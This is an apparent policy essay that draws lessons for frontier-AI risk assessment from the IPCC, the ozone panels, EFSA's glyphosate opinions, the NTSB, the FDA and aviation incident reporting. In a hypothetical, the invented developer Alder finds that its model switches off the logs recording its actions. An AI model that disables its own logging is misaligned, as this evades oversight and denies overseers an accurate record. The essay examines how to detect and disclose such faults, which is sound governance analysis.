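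A lone objector can't formally stop a report, because the IPCC may record differing views when consensus fails. But delegates can take the easier course of deleting the disputed passage, as *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, points out. A determined government will find it much easier to remove a true sentence than to get a false one past the authors, so the summary is more likely to have gaps than errors.

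The measured effects fit this fairly well. In recent assessments, the summaries grew by between 17 and 53 per cent during government review and approval. The notable exceptions were politically sensitive passages that delegates couldn't agree on, which shrank. Length is a crude measure, though, because a summary can also grow when delegates add qualifications to a clear statement.

The IPCC (2010) defends government approval as one of four protections for the science, alongside balanced author teams, thorough coverage of the literature and two stages of review. The better argument for approval is political, since UNFCCC negotiators usually don't question a view that their own governments have already approved (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*). The IPCC gives up some control over its wording in exchange for what Cash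 and colleagues call legitimacy.

### The country groups cut in Berlin

The best-known cuts came in April 2014, at a meeting in Berlin on the mitigation report, which covers ways of limiting climate change. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters observe the closed sessions, reported that delegates from 107 countries attended (*Summary report, 7–12 April 2014*, 2014). The authors' draft sorted countries into four groups by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, compared a leaked draft with the approved summary and found that the figures and text on these groups had been removed.

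The groups mattered because the 1992 convention had placed the heaviest obligations on a fixed list of richer countries, which did not include China and other fast-growing economies. Negotiators were due to conclude a new agreement in Paris the following year. The Third Pole, an environmental news site, reported that developing countries feared the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden. Rich countries objected to other parts of the draft.

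Two accurate tables of the same emissions can suggest different answers about which countries should make cuts, depending on how they group countries. Suppose that rich countries' annual emissions have fallen from 10 units to 9, those of fast-growing economies have risen from 4 to 8, and those of the poorest countries have stayed at 1. A table that groups countries as rich or developing shows developing countries' emissions rising from 5 to 9, matching those of rich countries. A table that splits developing countries into fast-growing and poorest shows that the fast-growing economies account for the whole rise.

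That July, the report's authors argued over the episode in the journal *Science*. David Victor and two colleagues called for more serious work on how to categorise countries, while Navroz Dubash and two others stressed that the way scientists present data has political implications. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the report, said in the Potsdam Institute's statement that the authors had tried to be explicit about their assumptions, an approach that "came under attack in Berlin".

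The deleted material remained in the full report and its technical summary, so governments had not suppressed the research. But a minister who read only the 33-page summary for policymakers would not have learned which group of countries had driven the growth in emissions.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws on observations of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022. Some disputes in these sessions are about how to interpret the science, but when a statement concerns relations between states or the UNFCCC talks, the session turns into ordinary diplomacy. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message of another summary in 2023.

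In 2021, governments approved an IPCC summary stating that humans are unequivocally warming the planet. They most resist findings that imply which countries should act or pay, much as Russia came to resist naming the attacker in Syria.

### Caution that comes from scientists

Some of the IPCC's caution comes from scientists rather than diplomats. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues compared past projections with what later happened. They concluded that scientists had underestimated at least some important changes, and that the bias was towards less alarming estimates. They attributed this bias to scientific norms. Researchers value restraint and scepticism, and dramatic claims attract more scrutiny, so a scientist who is unsure tends to choose the lower number.

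Sea level is their clearest case. In 2007, the IPCC projected a rise of 26 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s under its highest-emissions scenario. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because models at the time couldn't represent it. In 2013, the IPCC projected a rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 under a comparable scenario.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 report, and several of its authors had answered an earlier version of this criticism in 2008. They pointed out that the report openly discussed the missing ice processes, and it had indeed said that it could not give an upper limit. This is a fair defence of the report's honesty but a less convincing one of its usefulness, because a coastal engineer needs a number, and the number the report gave excluded the most worrying possibility.

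Another objection is that some errors in the record overstated warming or its effects. Surface temperatures rose more slowly between 1998 and 2012 than most climate models had projected. The 2007 assessment's chapter on Asia also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Brysse and her colleagues showed a tendency toward low estimates in several important cases, which does not mean that every IPCC estimate is too low.

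If this explanation is right, separating scientists from negotiators won't solve the problem. Climate scientists have a reason to set a high reporting threshold, because a scientist who raises a false alarm bears the consequences personally, while the whole profession shares the blame for failing to warn of a real danger. An AI assessor with no enforcement powers could face the same imbalance.

The glacier error led the UN and the IPCC to commission an outside review in 2010 from the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The review found that the assessment process had been successful overall, but that authors had not followed up reviewers' comments on the glacier claim carefully enough, and that some statements in the 2007 summary on impacts expressed high confidence on little evidence. It recommended a policy on conflicts of interest, editors with more power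 to make authors answer criticism, and a single term for the chair. It also proposed that governments send written comments before approval sessions, to shorten the all-night bargaining that favours large delegations.

The IPCC (2011) revised its procedures in response, including those for approval sessions, but it kept line-by-line approval. The review gave little reason to abolish it. The glacier claim had appeared in a chapter that governments merely accepted, not in the summary they negotiated. Outside scrutiny of the chapters would have done more to prevent the error than keeping diplomats away from the summary.

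### Welcoming a report or merely noting it

Joint approval is supposed to stop governments from disowning the science later, but it failed to do so in 2018. Three years earlier, UNFCCC negotiators had asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on how to avoid more. In October 2018, the IPCC reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

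In December most countries at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, wanted the subsidiary body on science to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The body works by consensus, so its meeting ended with no agreed text on the report. The conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" without endorsing its findings.

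All four governments belonged to the IPCC, whose members had approved the summary two months earlier. Because the two bodies were separate, a government could approve a finding in one and decline to act on it in the other without having to explain why. A duty to respond to each report within a set time would have made this harder and would not have required a merger.

Because the science was kept separate, a few governments could keep the finding out of one set of negotiations, but they could not keep it out of later ones. In 2021 the climate conference in Glasgow adopted a text recognising that limiting warming to 1.5°C required a 45 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, which was the IPCC's figure.

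Such arguments are still common. *Micro processes of relevance-making at the global science-diplomacy interface* (De Pryck, 2025) follows the two bodies from 2021 to 2023 and finds their relationship more contested than its reputation as a model suggests. *Controversy over 'Science and Equity' at Bonn Climate Talks* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that negotiators fought over text on science again in June 2026 and settled on a weak version that did not mention equity.

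### Holding up the next reports

Governments can also control when scientific assessments are published. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023, but its member governments still haven't agreed when to publish the three main reports, on physical science, impacts and mitigation. Reports published in 2029 would be too late to inform the next global stocktake, a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement that countries will finish at a conference in late 2028.

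Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three IPCC reports in 2028. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. In October 2026, delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed seven possible timetables to four. Under the slowest, the report on physical science would come out in May 2028 and the other two in April and July 2029.

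*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out practical reasons for taking more time, so it would be too simple to call resistance to the faster timetables obstruction. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and those timetables would leave them less than three years. Saudi Arabia said that overlapping reviews would overwhelm governments with few staff, and India said it was defending the participation of scientists from developing countries. India also pointed out that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and finishing all three reports by then no longer looked feasible.

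Oil exporters have an obvious interest in a stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions. Kenya has much less to gain from that, which suggests that the worry about capacity is partly sincere. But the least developed countries have some of the smallest delegations, and they want the faster schedule.

The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. Governments also failed to agree a budget there, which left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They met again online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, but put off the timetable until a session in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, saying work can continue "but under very difficult conditions". Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair,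 had warned that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

Having a separate scientific body did not prevent any of this, because the governments that negotiate at the UNFCCC also control the IPCC's budget and schedule. An AI panel could avoid the problem if its founding document fixed its publication dates and its funding for several years, so that delaying a report, rather than publishing it, would require its members' agreement.

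Svante Bodin, who once led Sweden's climate delegations, and the scientist Örjan Gustafsson think the divide between the IPCC and the UNFCCC is part of the problem. Under their proposals, summarised in Stockholm University's *Strengthening climate action* (2025), the IPCC would publish shorter reports more often, timed to the talks. The UNFCCC would have a say in the reports' scope and its own scientific advisory body to help negotiators use them. They don't want to merge the two institutions. But these reforms would presumably also need the consent of the governments that resist the faster timetable, and those governments already call it political to align the reports with the stocktake.

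### The ozone panels

Bodin and Gustafsson point to the Montreal Protocol as a more successful model. This 1987 treaty controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. Today three panels cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

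The panels work for the treaty's parties, who set their terms of reference and can send them further questions. But the scientists settle the scientific summary among themselves, without negotiating it line by line with the parties. So the panels, though attached to a treaty, have more control over their wording than the IPCC, which is formally separate from the climate treaty.

The parties used the reports directly in setting the rules. The 1987 treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1989 the first technology panel reported that the world could cut its use of them by more than 95 per cent by 2000. By then scientists had also linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from these chemicals. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.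 At later meetings they added more chemicals and set earlier deadlines.

When the parties tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, the change binds all of them without new ratification, and a two-thirds majority can adopt it if consensus fails. This legal device helped because it allowed new science to become a new rule within months.

The treaty also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the parties can suspend a violator's privileges. A separate committee of governments handles cases of non-compliance, so the panels can usually describe chemicals and technologies without accusing anyone. This looks like a separation of assessment and enforcement within a single treaty. The panels remained highly regarded even though their reports led to bans that cost companies a great deal.

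The arrangement came under more strain when experts had to judge individual requests. Countries could apply for exemptions to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide, and a committee under the technology panel reviewed each application. For 2005, the United States asked to use more than a third of its baseline amount. The parties couldn't settle the exemptions at their ordinary meeting and had to call an extraordinary one in March 2004.

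The panels probably succeeded more because their question was narrow than because they were attached to the treaty. They had to work out which chemicals on a short list destroy ozone and how quickly the world could stop using them. Scientists could check the answer with instruments on the ground, in aircraft and on satellites. Climate scientists, by contrast, have to deal with energy, farming, transport and land use all at once.

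Substitutes also existed or were within reach, and few people wanted CFCs except as a way to get something else, such as cold food or a clean circuit board. Electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with a CFC found that they could use water instead, or solder the boards in a way that needed no cleaning. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch.

The technology panel drew many of its members from industry, including companies that used the chemicals. These engineers knew which replacements worked, and once they said so publicly, other firms found it harder to claim that a phase-out was impossible. Some of them also worked for companies that stood to profit from a particular replacement. The panel's broad membership limited this problem because it included people from firms that sold competing replacements.

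Later negotiations over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are a rough test of how much attaching scientific panels to a treaty achieves without these advantages. HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first proposed using the Montreal Protocol to limit them in 2009. With substitutes now expensive, the ozone negotiations began to resemble the climate ones. Although the same panels advised the same parties, agreement took until 2016, largely because India and several hot countries worried about the cost of alternatives for air conditioning.

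### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI as a whole poses a broad question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but can't do this for frontier AI, which people use for almost anything. The paper finds no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI's risks. Even its own research agenda covers only catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and some forms of loss of control.

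That limit suggests a way to partly meet the condition. An expert panel could answer questions such as how often models of a certain kind break into a standard set of company networks, and a treaty or statute could attach that panel to the body that sets the limit. Attaching a panel on AI's effects on work, education or democracy would be harder, because the scientists would soon be arguing about values, as they were in Berlin.

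The condition on substitutes is the hardest for AI to meet. Chemists could remove the harmful property of CFCs and keep the useful one, but in Alder's model the same hacking skill is both useful and dangerous. Better safeguards or a more specialised model could replace the risky product for some customers. If neither works, limiting the model means giving up something people want, which gives governments more reason to fight over the assessment.

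AI has plenty of industry experts, and an assessor needs them because companies hold much of the evidence. But their incentives differ from those of the ozone engineers, because a CFC manufacturer could hope to sell the replacement, while an AI company whose best model is too dangerous to release may have nothing comparable to sell. When governments set up the UN's scientific panel on AI, they widely agreed on the need to protect it from big technology firms, although four of its 40 members work mainly for such firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The example of the ozone panels suggests looking for experts among the customers as well. Hospitals, banks and software companies that buy AI know a good deal about how it fails, and most of them could switch to a safer supplier.

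## Separating risk assessment from decisions in food, chemical and transport safety

National regulators have argued for more than forty years about whether the people who assess a risk should work apart from those who decide what to do about it. The argument started in the United States, where regulators' decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances had come under attack. Critics in industry doubted that the agencies' science was objective. Congress asked for a study of whether to move the science out of the agencies. A committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, did the work.

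### The Red Book

The committee's report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (National Research Council, 1983), became known as the Red Book. Two proposals for a separate assessor were circulating at the time. An industry group wanted a panel of scientists, under the National Academy of Sciences, to advise all the agencies on disputed chemicals. A bill in the House of Representatives would have created a council of 15 full-time scientists whose conclusions would have bound the regulators.

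The chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* divides the work into four steps, illustrated here with an invented solvent. Hazard identification establishes whether the solvent can cause cancer. Dose-response assessment estimates how the cancer rate rises with the amount people absorb, say two extra cases per 100,000 people for each milligram a day. Exposure assessment estimates how much people absorb, perhaps half a milligram a day for three million people. Risk characterization combines these figures into an estimate of 30 extra cases and states how uncertain it is. Deciding whether 30 cases justify a ban, a limit or a warning label is risk management.

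The committee thought the four steps involved policy as well as science. Regulators often worry about risks of between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, but the largest animal study on record, with 24,000 animals, could only measure the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1 per cent. Assessors therefore have to extend a curve far below the tested doses. The committee showed five curves that fitted the same experiment about equally well but gave very different risks at low doses. Biology rules out some curves, but an assessor who picks a cautious one from the rest is partly making policy. If Congress moved the assessors to a new body, that body would make this choice and have to answer to the public for it.

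In its *Recommendations*, the committee asked agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and choosing a response, but advised against a separate institution. Assessors need to know which responses are being considered, because each implies a different exposure, and officials need to ask assessors how far they can rely on an estimate. An outside body might also deliver its work late or in an unusable form. Critics of the proposals added that the regulator would still need its own scientists to interpret that work.

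The committee drew some of this from experience, which it surveyed in *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*. Congress had split responsibility for workplace hazards between the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which did research and recommended limits, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which set and enforced them. The committee found that this kind of separation hindered communication and caused delay. A court told OSHA to review all the studies behind a standard itself, so it hired its own health scientists and relied less on NIOSH. OSHA also tried to separate assessors from rule-writers internally, but had so few staff that the same people did both jobs.

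The committee recommended three changes instead of reorganisation: agencies would publish written assessments before deciding, outside scientists would review the assessments, and common guidelines would cover choices such as which curve to use. The evidence was best for outside review. The pesticide office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to submit its proposals to a scientific panel, and its final assessments were generally of high quality.

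The case against separation was weaker. The committee found no clear evidence that officials interfered less with the science where the two staffs were more separate. But it admitted that it relied heavily on its members' own experience, and it had looked at only a handful of American agencies, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

Thirteen years later, the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that scientists should hold discussions with the people affected throughout their analysis, rather than finishing the assessment before anyone else got involved. Characterizing a risk involves value judgements, and people who live with a hazard often know things that experts don't. If a factory pollutes a river, for example, an assessment of average exposure will miss families who eat its fish every day.

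By the time the National Research Council published *Science and Decisions* (2009), the main complaint about risk assessment was delay. The EPA had begun reassessing trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, in the 1980s and did not finish until 2011. *Science and Decisions* recommended that officials and assessors start by listing the possible responses, so that assessors would do only the analysis needed to choose between them. Levy (2009), one of its contributors, described risk assessment as a way of comparing options, "not as an end in itself". The report kept the Red Book's conceptual distinction between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them, but American advice had moved towards more contact between assessors and decision-makers, while Europe had moved towards less.

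### What Europe did after mad cow disease

For years, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe to eat despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease in cattle. In March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably caused a new disease in ten people. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had reassured people too much because it was anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction, but that it had not lied. The ministry responsible had looked after the interests of both farmers and consumers.

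Britain took food safety away from the agriculture ministry in 2000 but gave both assessment and policy to one new body, the Food Standards Agency. The European Commission instead tried to separate the two functions, first by moving its scientific committees out of the departments that dealt with agriculture and industry in 1997, and then by proposing a separate authority. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) thinks this authority would have taken longer to arrive without the BSE crisis.

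The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, and left decisions to the European Commission and the member states. The Commission, the European Parliament or a member state can ask EFSA for an opinion, and EFSA can also start one itself. Independent scientists on its panels vote on the opinion, and EFSA must publish it with any minority opinions. Commission officials may attend the panels' meetings but must not try to influence them. When the Commission decides, it must take into account EFSA's opinion and "other factors legitimate to the matter", such as cost, ethics and whether a control is practicable.

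The Commission can depart from the scientists' advice, but EU judges have made this difficult. In 2002 they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though a scientific committee had not considered it an immediate risk. But they held that institutions rejecting such an opinion must give reasons of comparable scientific weight. A body that makes such decisions therefore needs its own scientists, much as OSHA did.

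Germany divided its agency the same year. The chancellor had asked Hedda von Wedel, head of the federal audit office, to find the weaknesses in consumer protection. She had about six months, too little for the usual on-site audits, so her team relied on questionnaires, interviews and other people's material. In a later speech, *Risiken von Industrie-/Informationsgesellschaften*, she said she had recommended the split because the Commission was already moving toward one and because food safety needed scientific analysis in a field where economic interests conflicted. She had not compared the results of combined and separate agencies.

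The old agency closed in November 2002. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) took over its assessments, and the Federal Office of Consumer Protection and Food Safety (BVL) took on risk management. BVL authorises pesticides and veterinary medicines, while the 16 federal states and their local authorities carry out most food inspections. Both new bodies report to the same ministry, and von Wedel noted that BfR was less independent than she had proposed. In July 2002 Böschen and his colleagues, advising the German parliament's technology-assessment office, had suggested putting both in one organisation while keeping their tasks separate.

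Authorising a pesticide in Germany now involves four bodies. BfR assesses the danger to health, the environment agency assesses the effects on nature and groundwater, and a research institute assesses how well the product works (Böl 2015). BVL checks the product's chemistry and decides whether to authorise it. Specialists handle each question, but BVL has to wait for all three of the other assessments before it can decide.

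### Two answers on glyphosate

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, severely strained the European system. In March 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. Other official assessors soon added their own conclusions.

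| Assessor | Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer under any circumstances? | Public studies of glyphosate and of products containing it | Probably |
| EFSA, 2015 | Is glyphosate itself a carcinogen, and how much can people safely consume? | Public studies and companies' unpublished tests | Unlikely to be a carcinogen; 0.5 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight |
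| Joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency, 2016 | Do residues in food pose a cancer risk? | Public studies and companies' unpublished tests | Unlikely |
| US EPA, 2017 | Is glyphosate likely to cause cancer in people? | Public studies and companies' unpublished tests | Not likely |

Officials often explained the disagreement by saying that IARC assessed the hazard and the regulators assessed the risk. EU law defines a hazard as something that could cause harm, and risk as a combination of how likely and how severe that harm is. Sunlight is a cancer hazard, for example, but a minute of it carries almost no risk. Two parts of the WHO could therefore publish such different conclusions without contradicting each other.

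The distinction between hazard and risk doesn't fully explain why IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate, because EFSA also considered whether it was a hazard. EFSA used company studies that IARC couldn't examine, and it assessed the pure chemical, while IARC also considered the mixtures that farmers spray. The two bodies also interpreted the same mouse experiments differently. IARC gave more weight to tumour rates that rose with the dose, while the European assessors relied more on comparing each dosed group with untreated mice.

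The hazard assessment also affected the risk assessment. EFSA's limit for glyphosate allows a person weighing 70 kilograms to consume 35 milligrams a day. If all their food contained 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, they would have to eat 350 kilograms a day to reach that limit. But the calculation depends on there being a safe dose, which regulators usually don't assume for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. IARC had found strong evidence that glyphosate could damage DNA, and EFSA disagreed.

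EU food law requires EFSA to share information with any body doing similar work, but only EU and national bodies must resolve conflicting opinions with EFSA or publish a joint account of the conflict. IARC had no such duty, so politicians and campaigners could each cite the assessor they preferred. The same could happen with Alder's model if one laboratory reported that the model could break into company networks and another reported that it rarely did so with its safeguards on. Both findings could be correct, so a law that allows several assessors should make each state exactly which question it is answering.

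The political decision then stalled because the Commission, which wanted to renew glyphosate's licence for 15 years, could not get enough member states to agree. It had to extend the old licence twice before they approved a five-year renewal in late 2017. The German agriculture minister voted in favour although the environment ministry objected. In 2023 EFSA again found no reason serious enough to block renewal. Member states again failed to reach the required majority, and the Commission renewed the licence for ten years on its own authority.

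Separation let governments reject a renewal on political grounds without pressing EFSA to change its science. It was less successful at winning trust, and it did not settle doubts about whether assessors were independent of companies. More than a million people signed a petition in 2017 to ban glyphosate and make the studies behind pesticide approvals public. BfR had drafted the health assessment of glyphosate that EFSA reviewed, and was accused in a 2019 study for members of the European Parliament of copying about half the text of some chapters from the manufacturers' application. BfR replied that assessors routinely reuse an applicant's text once they have checked it and agree. Since 2021 companies have had to tell EFSA about relevant studies when they commission them, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide, and EFSA publishes far more of the data.

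The EPA both assesses and licenses pesticides, and it agreed with EFSA on glyphosate, which suggests that separating the two jobs had little effect on the conclusion. In 2022 a US appeals court threw out the EPA's assessment of glyphosate's effects on health, partly because the agency hadn't followed its own guidelines on cancer. The Red Book had recommended such guidelines so that outsiders could check the reasoning of a body that does both jobs.

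### An investigator that can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, identifies their probable causes and recommends changes. It can demand evidence but cannot write safety rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because investigators may have to criticise the department's regulators. Courts cannot admit the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. Pilots can report their own mistakes through a separate confidential scheme.

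When the board sends the Department of Transportation a recommendation, the department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board publishes the replies and grades them. By its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of the roughly 15,000 recommendations it has made since 1967.

That is impressive for a body with no power to compel anyone, but the figure is a generous measure of its influence. The board itself decides what counts as acceptable action. A recommendation that takes 20 years to succeed counts as much as one that takes a month, and a cheap, easy change counts as much as an expensive one.

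Some of the board's most important advice took effect only after more people had died. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board recommended automatic systems that would stop a train if its driver missed a signal. Railway companies objected to the cost, and the early technology was crude. Congress made the systems compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. The board counted 154 accidents since 1969 that such systems could have prevented, in which more than 300 people died.

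In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. For more than a decade the National Transportation Safety Board had urged the Federal Aviation Administration to require cockpit equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft, but the FAA had not done so. The board later calculated that the equipment would have alerted the airliner's crew almost a minute before the crash.

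The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) doesn't have to weigh a recommendation's cost against its benefits, as the Federal Aviation Administration usually must, so the advice that regulators ignore isn't always good. But this freedom is also one of the advantages of separation. An investigator who also had to write the rule might drop a costly idea before anyone outside heard of it, whereas the NTSB can keep repeating it until a regulator or Congress changes its mind. For a fast-moving hazard, though, the regulator's duty to reply to a recommendation within 90 days is a weak guarantee, because it can reply on time and still refuse.

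### Medicines regulators that assess and decide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles both scientific assessment and enforcement. Its doctors, statisticians and chemists review a company's trials, and its senior officials decide whether the company may sell the drug. The agency also inspects factories and can withdraw its approval later. For difficult cases, it can convene a committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's reviewers in public and then take a non-binding vote.

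Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the recommendations of the FDA's advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. The FDA disagreed with 22 per cent of the recommendations, and in about three-quarters of those disagreements it was more restrictive than the committee. This is not the pattern we would expect if a body that both assesses risks and enforces rules overruled its advisers to please industry. It fits the theory that a body with the power to stop a disaster will fear blame for failing to stop one.

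The exceptions, when the FDA goes against its committee's advice, can be damaging. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. On the main question, whether one successful trial was enough evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. An FDA statistician also objected. The agency approved the drug the following June because it reduced a protein in the brain, and the agency thought this reduction was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

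The committee didn't prevent the approval, but its public vote made it obvious that the FDA had overruled outside experts. This protection depends on the agency choosing to convene a committee. The FDA held 50 committee meetings on human drugs in 2012 and only 18 in 2021. The Red Book had recommended outside review before every major decision, which would have made it harder for the agency to avoid an unwelcome review.

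### Comparing joined and divided bodies

Medicines offer the closest comparison, because companies submit many of the same drugs to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency. The European agency's scientists recommend whether to approve a drug, and the Commission takes the legal decision. Officials from the two agencies compared 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and found that the final decisions matched in 98 per cent of cases. Dividing the tasks therefore seems to make little difference to the outcome. But the Commission nearly always follows the scientists' advice on medicines, so the European system is less divided in practice than in law.

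The European process is slower. Nicholas Downing and two colleagues found that, for new drugs approved between 2011 and 2015, the median review took 306 days at the FDA and 383 days in Europe. EU rules allowed 67 days for the Commission's decision, which could account for most of the gap. The FDA also had more ways of speeding up urgent applications, so the difference is at best a rough estimate of the time added by handing the decision to the Commission. A delay of two or three months is short compared with the decades that the EPA, which both assesses chemicals and decides how to regulate them, spent on trichloroethylene.

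The evidence on trust is even thinner. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 64 per cent of people in the EU had confidence in national and European food safety agencies as a source of information about food risks, compared with 47 per cent for their governments. This fits the argument that separation builds trust, but people may simply trust specialists more than politicians, and some of the national agencies also made policy. BfR's president, Andreas Hensel, praised the German split in BfR's *Jahresbericht 2012*, but his institute existed because of that split.

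Britain and Germany would be a useful comparison because both reorganised after BSE, but only Germany separated assessment from management. Researchers would need to know how often each country's assessors changed their conclusions under pressure, how long regulators took to turn warnings into orders, and how much the public trusted the system before and after. Neither government designed its reform to measure these things. Both reforms also followed a scandal and brought new leaders and more openness, so confidence could have recovered for reasons other than a change in who did the assessing.

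## Access to models and incident reports, with and without legal powers

A drug company that wants to sell in the United States sends its trial data to the FDA because the agency can refuse to approve the drug. Few assessors of frontier AI have comparable power over developers. The European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and fine companies that withhold it, but in Britain a developer decides whether to give AISI access to its model. Legal powers would give AISI's testers access to more models, though a firm's engineers may tell them less if the answers can lead to a fine.

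### When it pays a firm to disclose

Suppose Alder's engineers discover that its model sometimes switches off the logs that record what it does, and nobody outside the company knows. If Alder tells the regulator, it gets technical help worth 2 but expects a penalty of 5, so it ends up 3 worse off. If it hides the fault, the regulator finds out anyway with probability q and imposes a penalty of 30. Hiding therefore costs 30q on average, and disclosure pays when

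30q > 5 − 2, or q > 0.10.

All the numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare rules.

| Rule | Net result of disclosing | Average cost of hiding | Disclosure pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −3 | 30q | q is above 0.10 |
| Double the penalty for hiding | −3 | 60q | q is above 0.05 |
| Double both penalties | −8 | 60q | q is above 0.13 |
| No penalty for firms that disclose | +2 | 30q | Always |

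If a regulator doubles all its fines and changes nothing else, firms will report less to it, because the help it offers is still worth only 2. Whether a firm reports depends on the gap between the penalty for owning up and the penalty for getting caught, and on the chance of getting caught (q). If a power to seize logs raises q from 0.05 to 0.30, Alder switches from hiding the fault to reporting it, even though the body it reports to will punish it. An enforcer can therefore learn more than an adviser if it is good at detection, but may learn less if it punishes severely and detects little.

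Alder could also avoid learning about a fault by not testing for it. Suppose the penalty is 30 for a fault it concealed but only 8 for one it never noticed. If Alder doesn't test, its expected penalty is 8q, which is less than the 3 it loses by disclosing when q is below 0.375. So a law that punishes concealment also has to require firms to run the tests, or some will stop testing.

Employees can increase the chance that concealment is discovered, even without inspectors. In October 2026 former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report the following month listed weak protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules. Better protection would make concealment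 riskier for companies, although managers who expect leaks may put less in writing.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached pilots at TWA.

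The FAA responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting such near misses, and promised limited immunity to those who used it. Pilots and controllers were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which had no power over them, to collect the reports from 1976. The FAA still funds the scheme.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone to ask for details. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of filing. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the report to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. To qualify for this protection, the pilot must have filed within ten days, not broken the rule deliberately, and had no violation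 in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes fall outside the scheme, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities.

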